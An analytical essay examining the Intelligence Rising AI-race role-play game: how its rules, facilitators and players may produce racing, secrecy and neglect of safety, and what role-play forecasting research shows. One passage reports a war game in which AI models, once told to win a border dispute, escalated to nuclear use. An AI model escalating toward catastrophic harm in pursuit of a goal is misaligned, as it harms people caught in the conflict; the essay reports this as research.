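The procedure may also encourage some of the defections it reveals, since a player who has just spent half an hour negotiating might not think of cheating until the facilitator asks. Because the check is optional, the facilitators may have learned less about compliance in games where they did not use it.

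### Why no team delayed deployment

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the facilitator offered the deploying team a delay in almost all of the 43 games, but that "imminent safety concerns" never led a team to accept. It is hard to say how much this proves, because that depends on how many teams faced the choice and how much reason they had to worry.

Even a team that cares about safety may have a good reason to refuse. Suppose Alphabet's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and another turn of safety work would raise this to 85 per cent. If no other team is close, waiting makes a good ending more likely.

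But a turn lasts two years, and Tencent might use it to deploy a system with only a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If both companies deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is about 43 per cent. Assuming Alphabet could end the race by deploying now, waiting improves the overall odds only if the chance of Tencent catching up is below about 35 per cent. Above that, even an Alphabet team that cared only about avoiding disaster would deploy.

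Alphabet's players also have to estimate that chance without knowing what Tencent is doing in secret. If they want to win as well as avoid disaster, they will be less willing to wait.

### Pausing before RTAI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that pausing AI development before RTAI frequently led to better outcomes, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". A pause gave teams time to verify safety thoroughly before capabilities advanced too far, and it often prevented a catastrophe.

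Pausing often helped, yet no team chose to delay deployment. Holding back a system the team has already built is a different decision from pausing before RTAI, when the system does not exist yet. A team could pause in the third turn, finish its safety research in the fourth and deploy without hesitation in the fifth.

A successful pause might make a later delay less likely, because a team that has used the time to complete every safety technology has less to worry about when its system is ready. So although nobody delayed, some teams may have been well prepared while others cut corners.

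Pausing early is also easier to accept because no team has a winning system yet, and several teams can stop together while they put their research capacity into safety or ordinary products. A company that pauses after finishing RTAI gives up an immediate chance of winning, usually without any assurance that its rivals will wait too.

The report that pauses often prevented catastrophes is hard to reconcile with the report that few games had a treaty to slow down and that somebody usually broke it. Perhaps some teams paused without a treaty, because they were far enough ahead or because a government ordered them to. A treaty could also have bought useful time before a team broke it. Or "often" could mean most of a small number of games. This last explanation would fit the facilitators' statement that some of their optimism about coordination comes from a handful of games.

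Gruetzemacher and colleagues also do not say how many games included a pause, how long the pauses lasted, or whether a company team ever proposed one. Nor do they say whether the games that went better ended with a safe RTAI system or with no RTAI at all. Some cases would be hard to classify. If a team with an overwhelming lead completes the research for RTAI and then spends years checking the system before releasing it fully, one facilitator might call this a pause and another a delay.

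It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from pausing. Players who agree to stop may be more cautious or more willing to trust each other, so their games might have gone better anyway. The facilitators could not replay the same game without the pause to check.

Even if all four teams respect a pause, an outside developer may still make a breakthrough. The teams then have to decide whether to stay paused, and a company that was reluctant to stop could use the breakthrough as a reason to resume.

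### Safety champions

A safety champion emerges in almost every game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how often it is a company. They also leave open whether the player champions safety out of personal conviction or to gain soft power.

A team that starts arguing for safety only midway through the game may have sincerely changed its mind as the dangers became clearer. If it had only wanted soft power, it would have done better to start earlier. But a company that has fallen behind by the middle of the game also has a selfish reason to talk about safety, since a general slowdown would give it time to catch up.

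A company team's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than what it says in negotiations. A team can talk about safety without giving anything up, but putting half its dice into safety research or accepting inspections could lose it the race. Even these sacrifices aren't conclusive evidence, because a company about to deploy RTAI needs safety research for its own system. No company team that reached RTAI delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns.

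Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a champion is often crucial in steering the game towards safer deployment, though many things can still go wrong. A team that persuades the others to talk about safety still can't make them stop development. Almost every game has a champion, including those that end badly, so the presence of one can't by itself explain why some games end well. The facilitators' view that champions matter must therefore rest on what they saw particular teams do.

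## What the authors claim and why the patterns might carry over to real developers

The facilitators make two claims for Intelligence Rising. The modest one is that the game teaches its players about AI and helps people explore plausible futures. The stronger one is that what happened in the 43 games can guide real governments and companies. The first could be true without the second, just as a flight simulator with invented weather can train pilots well without predicting real weather.

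### How the claims changed from 2020 to 2025

In 2020, Avin and colleagues wrote that the game was meant to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. They called role-play a "promising methodology" for both and wrote that it had a "track record of high forecasting, strategic and educational utility" in fields such as business and medicine. As evidence, they cited experiments in which role-players predicted real decisions much better than people who only thought about those decisions. They warned that a role-play might still produce no new insights, or only irrelevant ones.

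By the 2024 preprint, the aim had changed from training professionals to raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the game as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes" but still useful for exploring plausible futures, because players can try almost anything. In the abstract they went further, saying they aimed to provide "valuable foresight" for policymakers, industry leaders and researchers.

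They kept this wording in the *Futures* article. They dropped the preprint's executive summary, which contained the line Axios quoted about companies stressing safety to governments and neglecting it internally, but the article still reports this behaviour. They also made a smaller change to the table of patterns. In the preprint's table, companies agree to build autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policy, but the article's table mentions only resources.

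In 2020, the authors credited role-play in general with forecasting value and cited experiments as support. In their 2025 article, they credited their own game with foresight but did not cite those experiments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call games one of the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures, citing a research agenda that Gruetzemacher co-wrote in 2021. A feasible method is practical to use but not necessarily accurate.

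They also changed their view of the game's fast technological progress. In 2020, they listed it as a limitation because experts disagreed about how soon such advances would come. By 2025, they thought the sped-up timeline had been surprisingly accurate and the technology tree a reasonable model of progress up to 2024. This suggests the designers had good technical judgement, but a good guess about how quickly language models would improve is little evidence of whether Alphabet would delay releasing one.

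### What the authors recommend

Some of the article's recommendations would be sensible even without evidence from the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise decision-makers to expect rapid change and to plan for much more uncertainty, even a few years ahead. Their main support comes from outside the game and includes a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress.

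Other recommendations depend more on what the facilitators saw. They recommend coordination on safety and verified treaties, and they want governments to consider strict regulation before scientists agree that it is needed or have compelling evidence of harm. They also want governments to consider whether the rules should cover chipmakers and governments' own AI research. Because a few companies know far more than everyone else about what they are building, the facilitators suggest that regulators could require them to be transparent, at least with officials, and that states should make their own technical assessments instead of relying on company lobbyists.

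Their most drastic advice is that governments should study nationalisation early instead of attempting it in a hurry, because they think regulation alone may not be enough. Nationalisation in the United States might require the Defense Production Act or a new law. They suggest it may be prudent to prepare the option now, with ample safeguards and attention to companies' concerns.

This advice closely follows the patterns in the game, where American government teams tried to take control late, when the companies were already strong enough to resist. The argument for preparing a government takeover would be much weaker if real companies would slow down without being forced to, or if real governments would step in sooner.

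### Why real companies might behave like company teams

A real AI company has rivals that may develop advanced AI first and a limited supply of researchers and computing power. It would share the harm from a disaster with everyone else but could keep much of the profit from success. The game gives company teams similar incentives. If teams race because of these incentives, it may not matter much that the players are not real executives.

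Role-play also suits the subject. Avin and colleagues cite Edward Parson, who argued in 1996 that the method works best when outcomes depend on several parties' decisions, nobody knows the full range of options, and large organisations may have to work together. A race to RTAI meets all three conditions. An analyst working alone has to guess each side's move and then how the others will respond, and the possibilities soon multiply.

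Many of the players knew a lot about AI. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players were working or training in these fields. Four of the groups came from AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this knowledge made the players' moves more realistic, though they don't report whether the groups from AI companies played differently.

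Taking a role can also change how a person sees a problem. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green describes a study by Babcock and colleagues, who gave two groups the same account of a legal dispute. They told one group in advance that it would represent the complainant and the other that it would represent the defendant. When asked for a fair judgement, the groups gave different answers, each interpreting the material in its own favour. Someone playing Alphabet may likewise come to feel that Alphabet's safety work is good enough, which would be hard to discover by asking the same person for a neutral opinion.

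Interaction can produce results that the players themselves don't believe. In 1999, the New Zealand government split up its remaining electricity generator. To learn how the new market would behave, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. Green reports that the executives ignored the results because they contradicted their beliefs about how companies would and should behave. A manager later told him that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had been costly. This is one manager's recollection, and people are less likely to tell stories about role-plays that predicted wrongly. But the example is closer to the AI case than most, because it involved competing companies in a market that was new to everyone.

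The behaviour of safety-conscious players may be the best reason to think the patterns carry over to real developers. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk and some work on it full-time. Players in other games often knew about the dangers too. Yet no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. If such people race when they play an AI company, executives who worry less should be at least as likely to race. The argument fails if the players portrayed executives as more reckless than real ones are, or if they took risks in the game that they would not take in real life.

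### Experiments on forecasting with role-play

In his own experiments, Green compared three ways of predicting people's decisions in six real conflicts, each between a few decision-makers with a lot at stake. In one, American football players and team owners disagreed about how to share revenue. In another, nurses went on strike over pay. A third was an investment decision at British Steel, which Green took from a television documentary and disguised. He chose cases that participants were unlikely to recognise, so that they couldn't just remember what had happened.

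Some participants read a description of a conflict and predicted the decision using their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made predictions from the same descriptions. Other participants acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green counted their decision as their forecast. Participants chose from a list of possible decisions, and a forecast was correct if it matched what had really happened.

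Role-play took 933 people to produce 158 forecasts, or about six people per forecast, but the forecasts were right more than twice as often as those made by unaided judgement.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a follow-up study, found similar results using eight conflicts, including five from earlier research. Green also scored how useful the forecasts were, since a forecast can be helpful without being exactly right, and the methods compared in much the same way.

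J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had worked on this question before Green. His review of the evidence, available on Wharton's website as *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), covers five real situations in which role-players also did much better than experts using unaided judgement. He found that role-play works best when two parties in conflict are responding to large changes.

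| Source | Real conflicts | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* | 5 | 16% of 172 forecasts | not tested | 56% of 143 forecasts |
| Green, first study | 6 | 28% (207 forecasts) | 37% (99 forecasts) | 64% (158 forecasts) |
| Green, follow-up | 8 | 32% of 357 forecasts | 31% of 102 forecasts | 62% of 105 forecasts |

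Random guessing is right 33 per cent of the time when the list has three options and 25 per cent when it has four. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a comment on Green's first study, Armstrong looked only at the cases in which people with conflicting roles interacted. Game theorists were right 28 per cent of the time, which he considered no better than chance, while role-players were right 61 per cent of the time. *Role Play Works*, an article on the same research, reports that students using unaided judgement were right 27 per cent of the time on these cases.

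In five of the six conflicts, the parties had to respond to each other. If the published figures are simple averages across conflicts, game theorists and role-players must both have been right about 80 per cent of the time on the sixth. Unaided judgement was right only about a third of the time there, so role-play still beat it easily. But role-play seems to have beaten the game theorists only where the parties had to respond to each other. This is encouraging for Intelligence Rising, in which teams constantly do so.

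Other researchers criticised the first study. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion and offered further evidence. He also defended judging game theory by how well it forecasts. Armstrong thought the study's design was biased in favour of game theory, and that role-play's true advantage was therefore probably larger than it appeared. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had promoted role-play himself and at least three of Green's conflicts came from Armstrong's earlier research. Green also ran the follow-up and reused some of the conflicts, so it is not an independent replication.

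Even so, the gap is large and appears in both of Green's studies, which is a good reason to prefer role-play to asking an expert what two sides in a dispute will do. It also suggests that players don't need to be experts, since the role-players in Green's experiments were university students.

### From pay disputes to a race for RTAI

Green could check his forecasts because the disputes had already ended. Nobody has built RTAI in a race between four organisations, so nobody can check how accurate Intelligence Rising is. The accuracy of about 60 per cent in pay disputes and business decisions can't simply be assumed to apply to the game.

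His role-players also had much less to predict. They acted out a single conflict and chose from a short list of decisions. A game of Intelligence Rising covers about ten years and depends on many decisions, each of which affects the next. If a role-play had an independent 62 per cent chance of matching reality at each of five important decisions, it would get all five right only 9 per cent of the time.

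This is a good reason not to treat any one game as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt the broad patterns the facilitators describe. A game could wrongly predict who invades Taiwan, or which company reaches RTAI first, and still correctly show that companies leave safety work until late.

The descriptions in Green's experiments came from neutral, informed observers of real events, so the players started with a fairly accurate picture of what each party wanted. The designers of Intelligence Rising had to invent the future that players respond to. They decided how much safety research costs and how quickly a rival can catch up, and a facilitator rules on what each move achieves. If the designers or the facilitator misjudged these things, players could respond sensibly and still behave differently from real companies.

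Playing more games wouldn't fix such a mistake. An average of 62 per cent across eight conflicts could mean that role-players were right about 62 per cent of the time in each one, or that they were nearly always right in five and nearly always wrong in the other three. Anyone who ran one of those three conflicts 43 times would keep getting the same wrong answer, and might become very confident in it. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are all versions of one scenario, so consistent results across them don't show that the results match reality.

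The race only partly meets Armstrong's conditions. RTAI would be a large change and the parties are in conflict, but there are four of them instead of two. Teams often form an American and a Chinese bloc, which brings the game closer to the kind of conflict in which role-play has done well. But American companies still compete with each other and deceive their own government, and this behaviour matters most for judging real developers.

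Game theory, one alternative to role-play, might forecast the behavior of AI companies better than it forecast the outcomes in Green's experiments. Green mentions Ghemawat and McGahan, who studied electricity companies and suggested that game theory is most likely to forecast well when a few competitors know each other and meet repeatedly. Leading AI companies are in much the same position. A fair test of the facilitators' patterns would therefore compare them with a game theorist's predictions as well as an expert's unaided opinion.

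### The game as teaching and exploration

The modest claim, that the game helps people explore plausible futures, needs much less evidence. The game only has to produce situations that could happen and that somebody might otherwise overlook. If a company secretly builds weapons in exchange for visas in only one session, planners can still consider how a government would detect such a deal.

The game can also reveal what people find hard to imagine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. The facilitators point out that the East India Company once had extraordinary power, so the players may have dismissed this future too quickly, though they may have been right about how markets work.

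Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise four types of game that can inform policy, which Elizabeth Bartels described in a 2020 dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. In a system exploration game, experts reveal how they think a policy problem works and how it may develop. An alternative conditions game is used to compare decisions made in different circumstances, an innovation game to look for new options, and an evaluation game to judge players' actions against a standard.

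Intelligence Rising most resembles system exploration. It does not work well as an alternative conditions game because the facilitators did not systematically change one condition at a time, for example by running the same race with and without secret research. Players can invent policies, but those on government teams often struggled to. The facilitators have opinions about which endings are good, but they did not score teams' decisions against a fixed standard.

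If Intelligence Rising is a system exploration game, its patterns are partly evidence of what informed people believe. When players who work in AI governance have Alphabet cut corners on safety, they may be showing how they expect Alphabet to act, though they could be wrong. Their expectations are useful to know because such people advise governments and sometimes work for AI companies.

The authors place Intelligence Rising closer to games that teach through experience, and they describe what players seemed to learn. Many became less certain about how AI would develop and less confident that good intentions would be enough. They came to appreciate how much cybersecurity and computing power matter, and playing an unfamiliar role helped them understand other organisations' motives. In the first turns, players usually worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, but in later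 turns they worried more about catastrophes.

Players also appear to have enjoyed the early versions, since Avin and colleagues report that most wanted to play again and many wanted to read more about the subject. After each game, facilitators revealed what had happened in secret and asked players to record any results of actions they disagreed with. They also told players that the game assumed unusually fast progress. This let players question the scenario before they drew lessons from it.

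The two claims are not fully independent, however. Learning that many outcomes are possible is useful even if the game's patterns are unrealistic, but a player who leaves convinced that AI companies will always neglect safety in a race has learned something useful only if real companies tend to do that. The realism of the patterns therefore matters more the better the game is at changing people's minds.

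Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their account of what players learned rests on impressions during and just after games. They describe a separate study using surveys and interviews to measure the effects more rigorously. In the preprint, they listed it as forthcoming work by Lara Mani and others, but in the *Futures* article they say only that it will appear in due course. They report no results from it in either version. Mani contributed to the online version of the game, so the study would not be entirely independent of the people who made it.

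## The case that the game itself produces the patterns

A flaw in the game's design could produce the same behaviour 43 times. Players respond to a situation the designers built. If racing is the best way to win, players who race may only be showing that they understood the rules.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they built in part of the pattern by designing the game so that, "unless governments take proactive action on regulation or foresight, companies will race ahead" and create problems that states then have to deal with. Their finding that companies outpace governments in most games therefore can't count as a discovery about AI companies. The games could still show whether government players would act in time to prevent the race, and those players usually didn't.

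### How the rules lead to racing

Even the slowness of governments comes partly from the rules. A government team has two policy actions per turn, so in a five-turn game it has ten actions to regulate AI, fight elections, defend its networks and deal with its rivals. The designers introduced this limit to make attention scarce. A real government has many departments that can work on different problems at the same time.

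Company teams have to use all their research capacity every turn, whether on safety or products. They can't return money to shareholders instead. In the early games with fixed rules, Avin and colleagues saw players pursue ever more advanced technology even when its value was unclear. This may be partly because players had little else to do with their dice. Players also felt overwhelmed by the number of possible projects. The designers thought this was "to some extent an artefact of the game mechanics", but suspected that it also reflected a real problem.

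The competition for researchers is linked even more directly to the rules. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to explore competition for it, and they expected the resulting tension to push players towards more creative solutions. Poaching is an obvious solution when talent is scarce and a team can take some from its rival.

The game's fast technological progress adds to the pressure. Avin and colleagues chose this pace partly to make the setting more engaging and dramatic. If a major advance is possible every two years and a game has only five turns, a company that spends one turn on something else gives up a fifth of its chances to make one.

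### Late safety work, secrecy and the last turn

Teams divide one research allocation between safety and capabilities. A new capability can bring in money or researchers next turn, while safety research mainly matters later, when a team rolls for the safety of its RTAI system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the safety check and the conditions for victory among the rules relevant to late safety work. In real companies, some safety research brings benefits sooner, because a system that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.

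Players also know roughly when a game will end, and nobody can punish a team for what it does in the last turn. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

Suppose breaking a promise gains a company 2 points now but loses it 3 points next turn, when the others retaliate. If the company cares only about points, it should keep the promise only if the chance of another turn is above two-thirds. Players can easily believe this in the second turn of five, but not in the fifth, when they know no turn will follow. Players who expect everyone to cheat in the fifth turn also have less reason to behave well in the fourth, since good behaviour won't lead others to cooperate later. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

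The approaching end of the session may also explain some refusals to delay deployment. A team that postpones RTAI when the session is nearly over may never get to deploy it. After several hours of play, its members may also want to see the result of the dice roll.

Real companies have no scheduled last turn. They have to deal with the same regulators, customers and staff next year, so they have a reason to protect their reputations. But a company that expected RTAI to settle the competition for good might behave as if the last turn were close.

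The contrast between public promises and private conduct also comes from the rules. A team can hide only one of its two policy actions, so players who have thought of one responsible move and one ruthless move will naturally hide the ruthless one. When the facilitator runs a defection check, each party to a treaty also receives a private invitation to cheat.

### Why American companies stay out of government hands

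Facilitators usually require a US government team to pass extra checks before it can nationalise a company, which can make nationalisation much less likely. If the team had a 70 per cent chance of passing each check, it would succeed 70 per cent of the time with one check but only 34 per cent of the time with three.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit the companies' soft power and money with holding off the government, but soft power can count directly in the roll to resist a takeover. Their explanation may therefore describe how facilitators resolve takeover attempts more than how players behave.

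The same rulings affect the comparison between the United States and China. The facilitators attribute much of China's success at developing safe RTAI at home to how easily it can nationalise its companies. Because their own rulings made this easier for China, the games can't independently show that China would coordinate better. The games are also weaker evidence for the advice that governments should prepare for nationalisation early, although the checks represent real obstacles in American politics and law.

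Bargains over autonomous weapons depend on the rules too. The designers put the weapons in the technology tree, where governments can see them, but governments usually need a company's talent to develop them.

### An illustration: two companies and the cost of disaster

The rules also affect how much a team has to fear from a disaster. The numbers in this illustration are invented and do not come from the game.

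Alphabet and Microsoft are both close to RTAI, and each can be careful or rush. A careful system is safe 90 per cent of the time and a rushed one 60 per cent. If only one company rushes, it deploys alone because the other isn't ready in time. If both make the same choice, they deploy together. A company that deploys alone gains 10 points if its system is safe. Two companies that deploy together gain 5 points each if both systems are safe. An unsafe system causes a disaster, and nobody gains anything.

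The table gives Alphabet's average result. In the last column, each company also loses 10 points if there is a disaster, even if it did not deploy.

| Alphabet | Microsoft | Chance of disaster | Alphabet's result if disaster costs nothing extra | Alphabet's result if disaster costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 19% | 4.05 | 2.15 |
| Rushes | Careful | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Careful | Rushes | 40% | 0 | −4 |
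| Rushes | Rushes | 64% | 1.8 | −4.6 |

If disaster carries no extra penalty, Alphabet should rush no matter what Microsoft does. Rushing gets it 6 instead of 4.05 if Microsoft is careful, and 1.8 instead of 0 if Microsoft rushes. Microsoft faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1.8 each, when they would have got 4.05 each if both had been careful.

With the same technology and rivalry but a disaster penalty of 10, Alphabet should be careful whatever Microsoft does. Being careful rather than rushing gets it 2.15 instead of 2 if Microsoft is careful, and reduces its loss from 4.6 to 4 if Microsoft rushes.

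The differences are small because a cost of 10 is close to the point where the best choice changes. Rushing is always better if the cost is below 7.5, and care is always better if it is above about 9.3. Between those figures, Alphabet does best by doing the opposite of Microsoft.

In Intelligence Rising, a company team fails to win if a rival beats it or if an unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone. A player may still dislike the thought of a catastrophe, but the victory conditions make it no worse than coming second. For a real executive, a catastrophe could be far worse than losing to a rival, because executives and their families would have to live through it.

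That is a strong reason to expect more caution from real companies, but they might still rush. A company's shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Executives may also be too confident in their own systems. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 10 points, but Alphabet's managers wrongly believe that a rushed system is safe 85 per cent of the time. Against a careful Microsoft, they would expect to gain 7 points by rushing and only 2.15 by being careful, so they could rush even if they feared a disaster as much as anyone.

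### A war game with AI players

An explicit goal can change how players behave even when the rest of the scenario stays much the same. In 2026, War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, published an account of a war game in which AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a long, bitter border dispute. In the first of three versions, the players set their own agendas, and the crisis never became a war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again backed down, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the experimenters told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

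The results surprised the experimenters, who had expected escalation from the start. Kenneth Payne, another researcher, had found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed such escalation on the models' training text, which contains much about deterrence and coercion. The experimenters suggested the cause might be the goals a game gives its players.

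But they ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that their results can't show which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves, while theirs initially had no set goals and could make any move they liked. The experimenters don't know which difference mattered.

Intelligence Rising has explicit goals. Its policy actions are free-form, but teams choose their research from a technology tree, and those choices make up much of the race. If either explicit goals or menus of options make players more aggressive, the effect could be present in all 43 games. The experiment gives some reason to suspect this, but it tested AI models in a border crisis, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be on people playing Alphabet.

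Formal victory conditions can't be the whole explanation. The designers wrote them only after the first tabletop version, and players of that version already pursued more advanced technology in almost all games. This evidence is limited, because Avin and colleagues had played few such games. Those players also had a technology tree and scarce talent, which may have encouraged the same behavior.

The War on the Rocks article also argues that games give human players a strong bias towards action, which does not match real life. Each company team in Intelligence Rising has two policy actions to use every turn, and few people join a game to do nothing. A real board can postpone a product for six months and work on other things.

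The best way to separate the effects of the rules would be to change one at a time. A designer could give safety its own budget in half the games, or hide from players which turn will be the last. With AI players, a computer can run hundreds of games in hours. The results would mainly show how those models play, though, so researchers would still have to compare them with games played by people.

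### The facilitators

Facilitators can influence a game at almost every stage. For example, a facilitator can help start the final race to deploy RTAI by announcing a breakthrough from outside.

Three people designed the game, ran all 43 sessions and wrote the analysis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this means "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They note that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks.

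All three work on the future or safety of AI. Avin is a researcher at CSER, Fox directs research at the London Initiative for Safe AI, and Gruetzemacher wrote his doctoral dissertation on forecasting transformative AI. They know the subject well, but people who have spent years thinking about AI races may be quicker to see one. Their published backgrounds do not mention running a technology company.

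Some war games use separate adjudicators, known as a white cell, when designers want more objective rulings or expect players to distrust the facilitator. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator generally makes the rulings, and 33 of the 43 games had only one facilitator. The other ten had two or three, who could question each other's rulings.

The three also shared lessons between games, which helped them run sessions more consistently but made their impressions less independent. If Avin told Fox that companies tended to neglect safety until the end, Fox would be more likely to notice it. Each facilitator listed their impressions separately before the three pooled them for the article. This stopped any one of them from dominating the discussion at the start, but it couldn't remove beliefs they already shared.

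The facilitators' financial interest seems modest. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games, and facilitators could receive a fixed fee for those, but they often worked for free. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker connected with the effective altruism movement, helped fund both papers. In 2024, a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay, whose purposes include raising awareness of AI risks, took over the game. Games in which companies act recklessly serve that purpose better than games in which they behave well, though nothing suggests that the facilitators deliberately shaped their account to serve it.

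Some of their reports also run against their sympathies. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet they portray the Chinese government team as typically more responsible than the American one. Over the years, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially under an agreement that protects Western autonomy. They are therefore less likely to have seen only what they wanted to see, even if their own rulings on nationalisation contributed to the result.

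No named outside critic appears to have published a detailed critique of Intelligence Rising, and the most specific published criticisms come from its facilitators. They would like other teams to develop and run their own AI role-plays so that everyone can compare results. Axios mentions a more general worry, shared even by some people who think powerful AI can be safe, that seeing its development as a race will push developers towards dangerous choices. If this worry is right, a game about a race could encourage the behaviour it is meant to warn against.

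### The players

People who already worry about AI races played many of the games. The five games at effective altruism conferences were much larger than most, with 20 to 60 participants each. If the other 38 games had about ten players each, conference players made up between a quarter and two-fifths of all players.

Groups from AI companies played only four of the games. University courses and non-profits, including think tanks, played seven each, student groups and non-academic training courses six each, academic groups three, and insurance companies two. Other kinds of groups played the remaining three. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth and were already interested in AI strategy or risk. Of the 35 games with a listed location, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore.

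Avin and colleagues noticed early on that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but no similar idea about the chief executive of a technology company or the head of an AI laboratory. Players who don't know how a chief executive makes decisions may rely on news stories or warnings about AI races. A team that races may then be acting out a common belief about technology companies.

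Later players knew more about AI risk and seemed more confident in their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this knowledge tended to focus games on the difficulties of races and coordination. But someone can know a lot about AI risk without knowing how Microsoft decides whether to release a product. These players may have concentrated on races because they understood the real situation better, or because they had read the same arguments as the facilitators.

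### Whether the rules copy real life

A rule that causes a behaviour can still be realistic. If companies in the game compete for researchers because researchers are scarce, real companies may do the same, since researchers are scarce in real life too. The designers based the talent rule on what they saw in the industry in 2019. Real companies also have to choose how to use limited computing power, since a chip running a safety experiment can't train a new model at the same time.

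Secrecy has become more realistic since the designers added it to the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that AI research has gone from very open to much more secretive over several years. The extra checks on American nationalisation also make sense, though nobody knows how hard they should be to pass.

Secret research, espionage, poaching and autonomous weapons all came up in the free-form games, before the rules introduced a fixed technology tree and a scarce supply of talent, so the designers may have based rules on what players were already doing. But Avin and colleagues say only that each topic came up in at least one of those games, and even in those games a facilitator's view of the world determined the results of players' moves.

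The rules could also make the race too mild. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small companies have led the development of the most innovative AI. With more developers, more companies would have to agree to slow down, and each would have more rivals to worry about.

If the rules copy real incentives, the games are useful for working out where those incentives lead. But evidence that real companies face the same incentives has to come from outside the game. The case that they do is fairly good for scarce resources and secrecy, and weakest for the scheduled ending and the rule that a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

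### Behaviour that no rule required

The Chinese government and company teams planned their moves together without being told to, and the American teams could have done the same. The players' beliefs about China seem to explain this difference better than the rules do, though those beliefs may be wrong.

No rule requires players to champion AI safety, yet someone does in almost every game. The threat of a shared defeat and the chance to gain soft power both give players a reason to raise the subject. But many players already cared about AI safety before they arrived, so fewer people might champion it in another group.

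Teams could also have delayed deployment, but none did so over imminent safety concerns. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the rules had not rewarded deployment.

American companies sometimes refused to develop autonomous weapons, even when they could have asked for government resources in return. Because some company players were willing to give up an advantage on principle, it is harder to blame the absence of delays on the rules alone. But a team that refuses a weapons contract gives up a few visas or some money, while holding back RTAI can make it lose the game.

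## How consistent the patterns are across sessions

The list of company behaviours comes from three people's memories and an incomplete set of notes. Any estimate of how regular each behaviour was therefore depends on what the facilitators recorded and remembered, and on how they combined their impressions.

### From game notes to a list of patterns

The Intelligence Rising team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. On it, facilitators gave the date, location, type of group and any changes to the format, then described the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. They also ranked how strongly eleven themes had featured, including espionage, military threats, competition for researchers, and agreements between states or companies.

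Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they had only 17 completed forms for the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client that covered similar topics. Together, the forms and reports cover at most about 28 games, so at least about 15 have neither. When the researchers submitted their article in September 2024, the oldest games were four years old.

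The paper doesn't say which games had forms. If facilitators skipped the form whenever they were busy, the 17 games may be fairly typical. If they were more likely to write up dramatic games, the notes would later have reminded them mostly of those games.

Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, used the forms to prepare a refresher document for each facilitator, covering only games that person had run. The facilitators could have read each other's forms but rarely did. In a discussion Saeri led, they settled on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI, which storylines, strategies and behaviours had recurred, and how their own views had changed. Working alone, each facilitator then wrote a list of answers.

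The facilitators next met on Miro, an online whiteboard, where each answer appeared as a sticky note. They sorted the notes into groups, named the groups and added observations as they talked. For the question about recurring behaviour, they identified 25 trends in 12 groups.

Writing the lists separately was sensible, because if all three facilitators independently wrote that companies leave safety work until late, that is better evidence than if one wrote it and the other two agreed in the meeting. But the authors published only the combined list, so readers can't tell how many facilitators had noted each trend, or which trends came up only in discussion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say in the preprint's summary that "an independent party" conducted the exercise, but Saeri, who conducted it, is a co-author of the paper.

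The second question also favoured consistency. The facilitators asked themselves what had recurred, so they were less likely to list behaviours that varied from game to game. They did not have to list the games in which companies did not race. The list therefore probably makes the games look more alike than they were.

No facilitator saw even half of the games. Avin ran or helped to run 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, so their statements that something happened "in most games" combine three partial memories. A behaviour could have been very common in one facilitator's games and fairly rare in another's, and the combined list would not show it.

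The facilitators also found it harder to follow the whole story in online games, where players used many video chats and private messages at once. At least 18 of the 43 games seem to have taken place online: all 13 before in-person play resumed in 2022, and five later ones. Online players tended to be more distracted and less creative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these differences did not directly affect the storylines, so they analyse both kinds of game together. But a company might use a private message to make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, and the facilitators probably missed more of these promises in online games.

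### How often each behaviour occurred

For most behaviours, the paper gives a word or phrase instead of a number. The table shows this wording for the main behaviours involving companies, and the games it seems to apply to.

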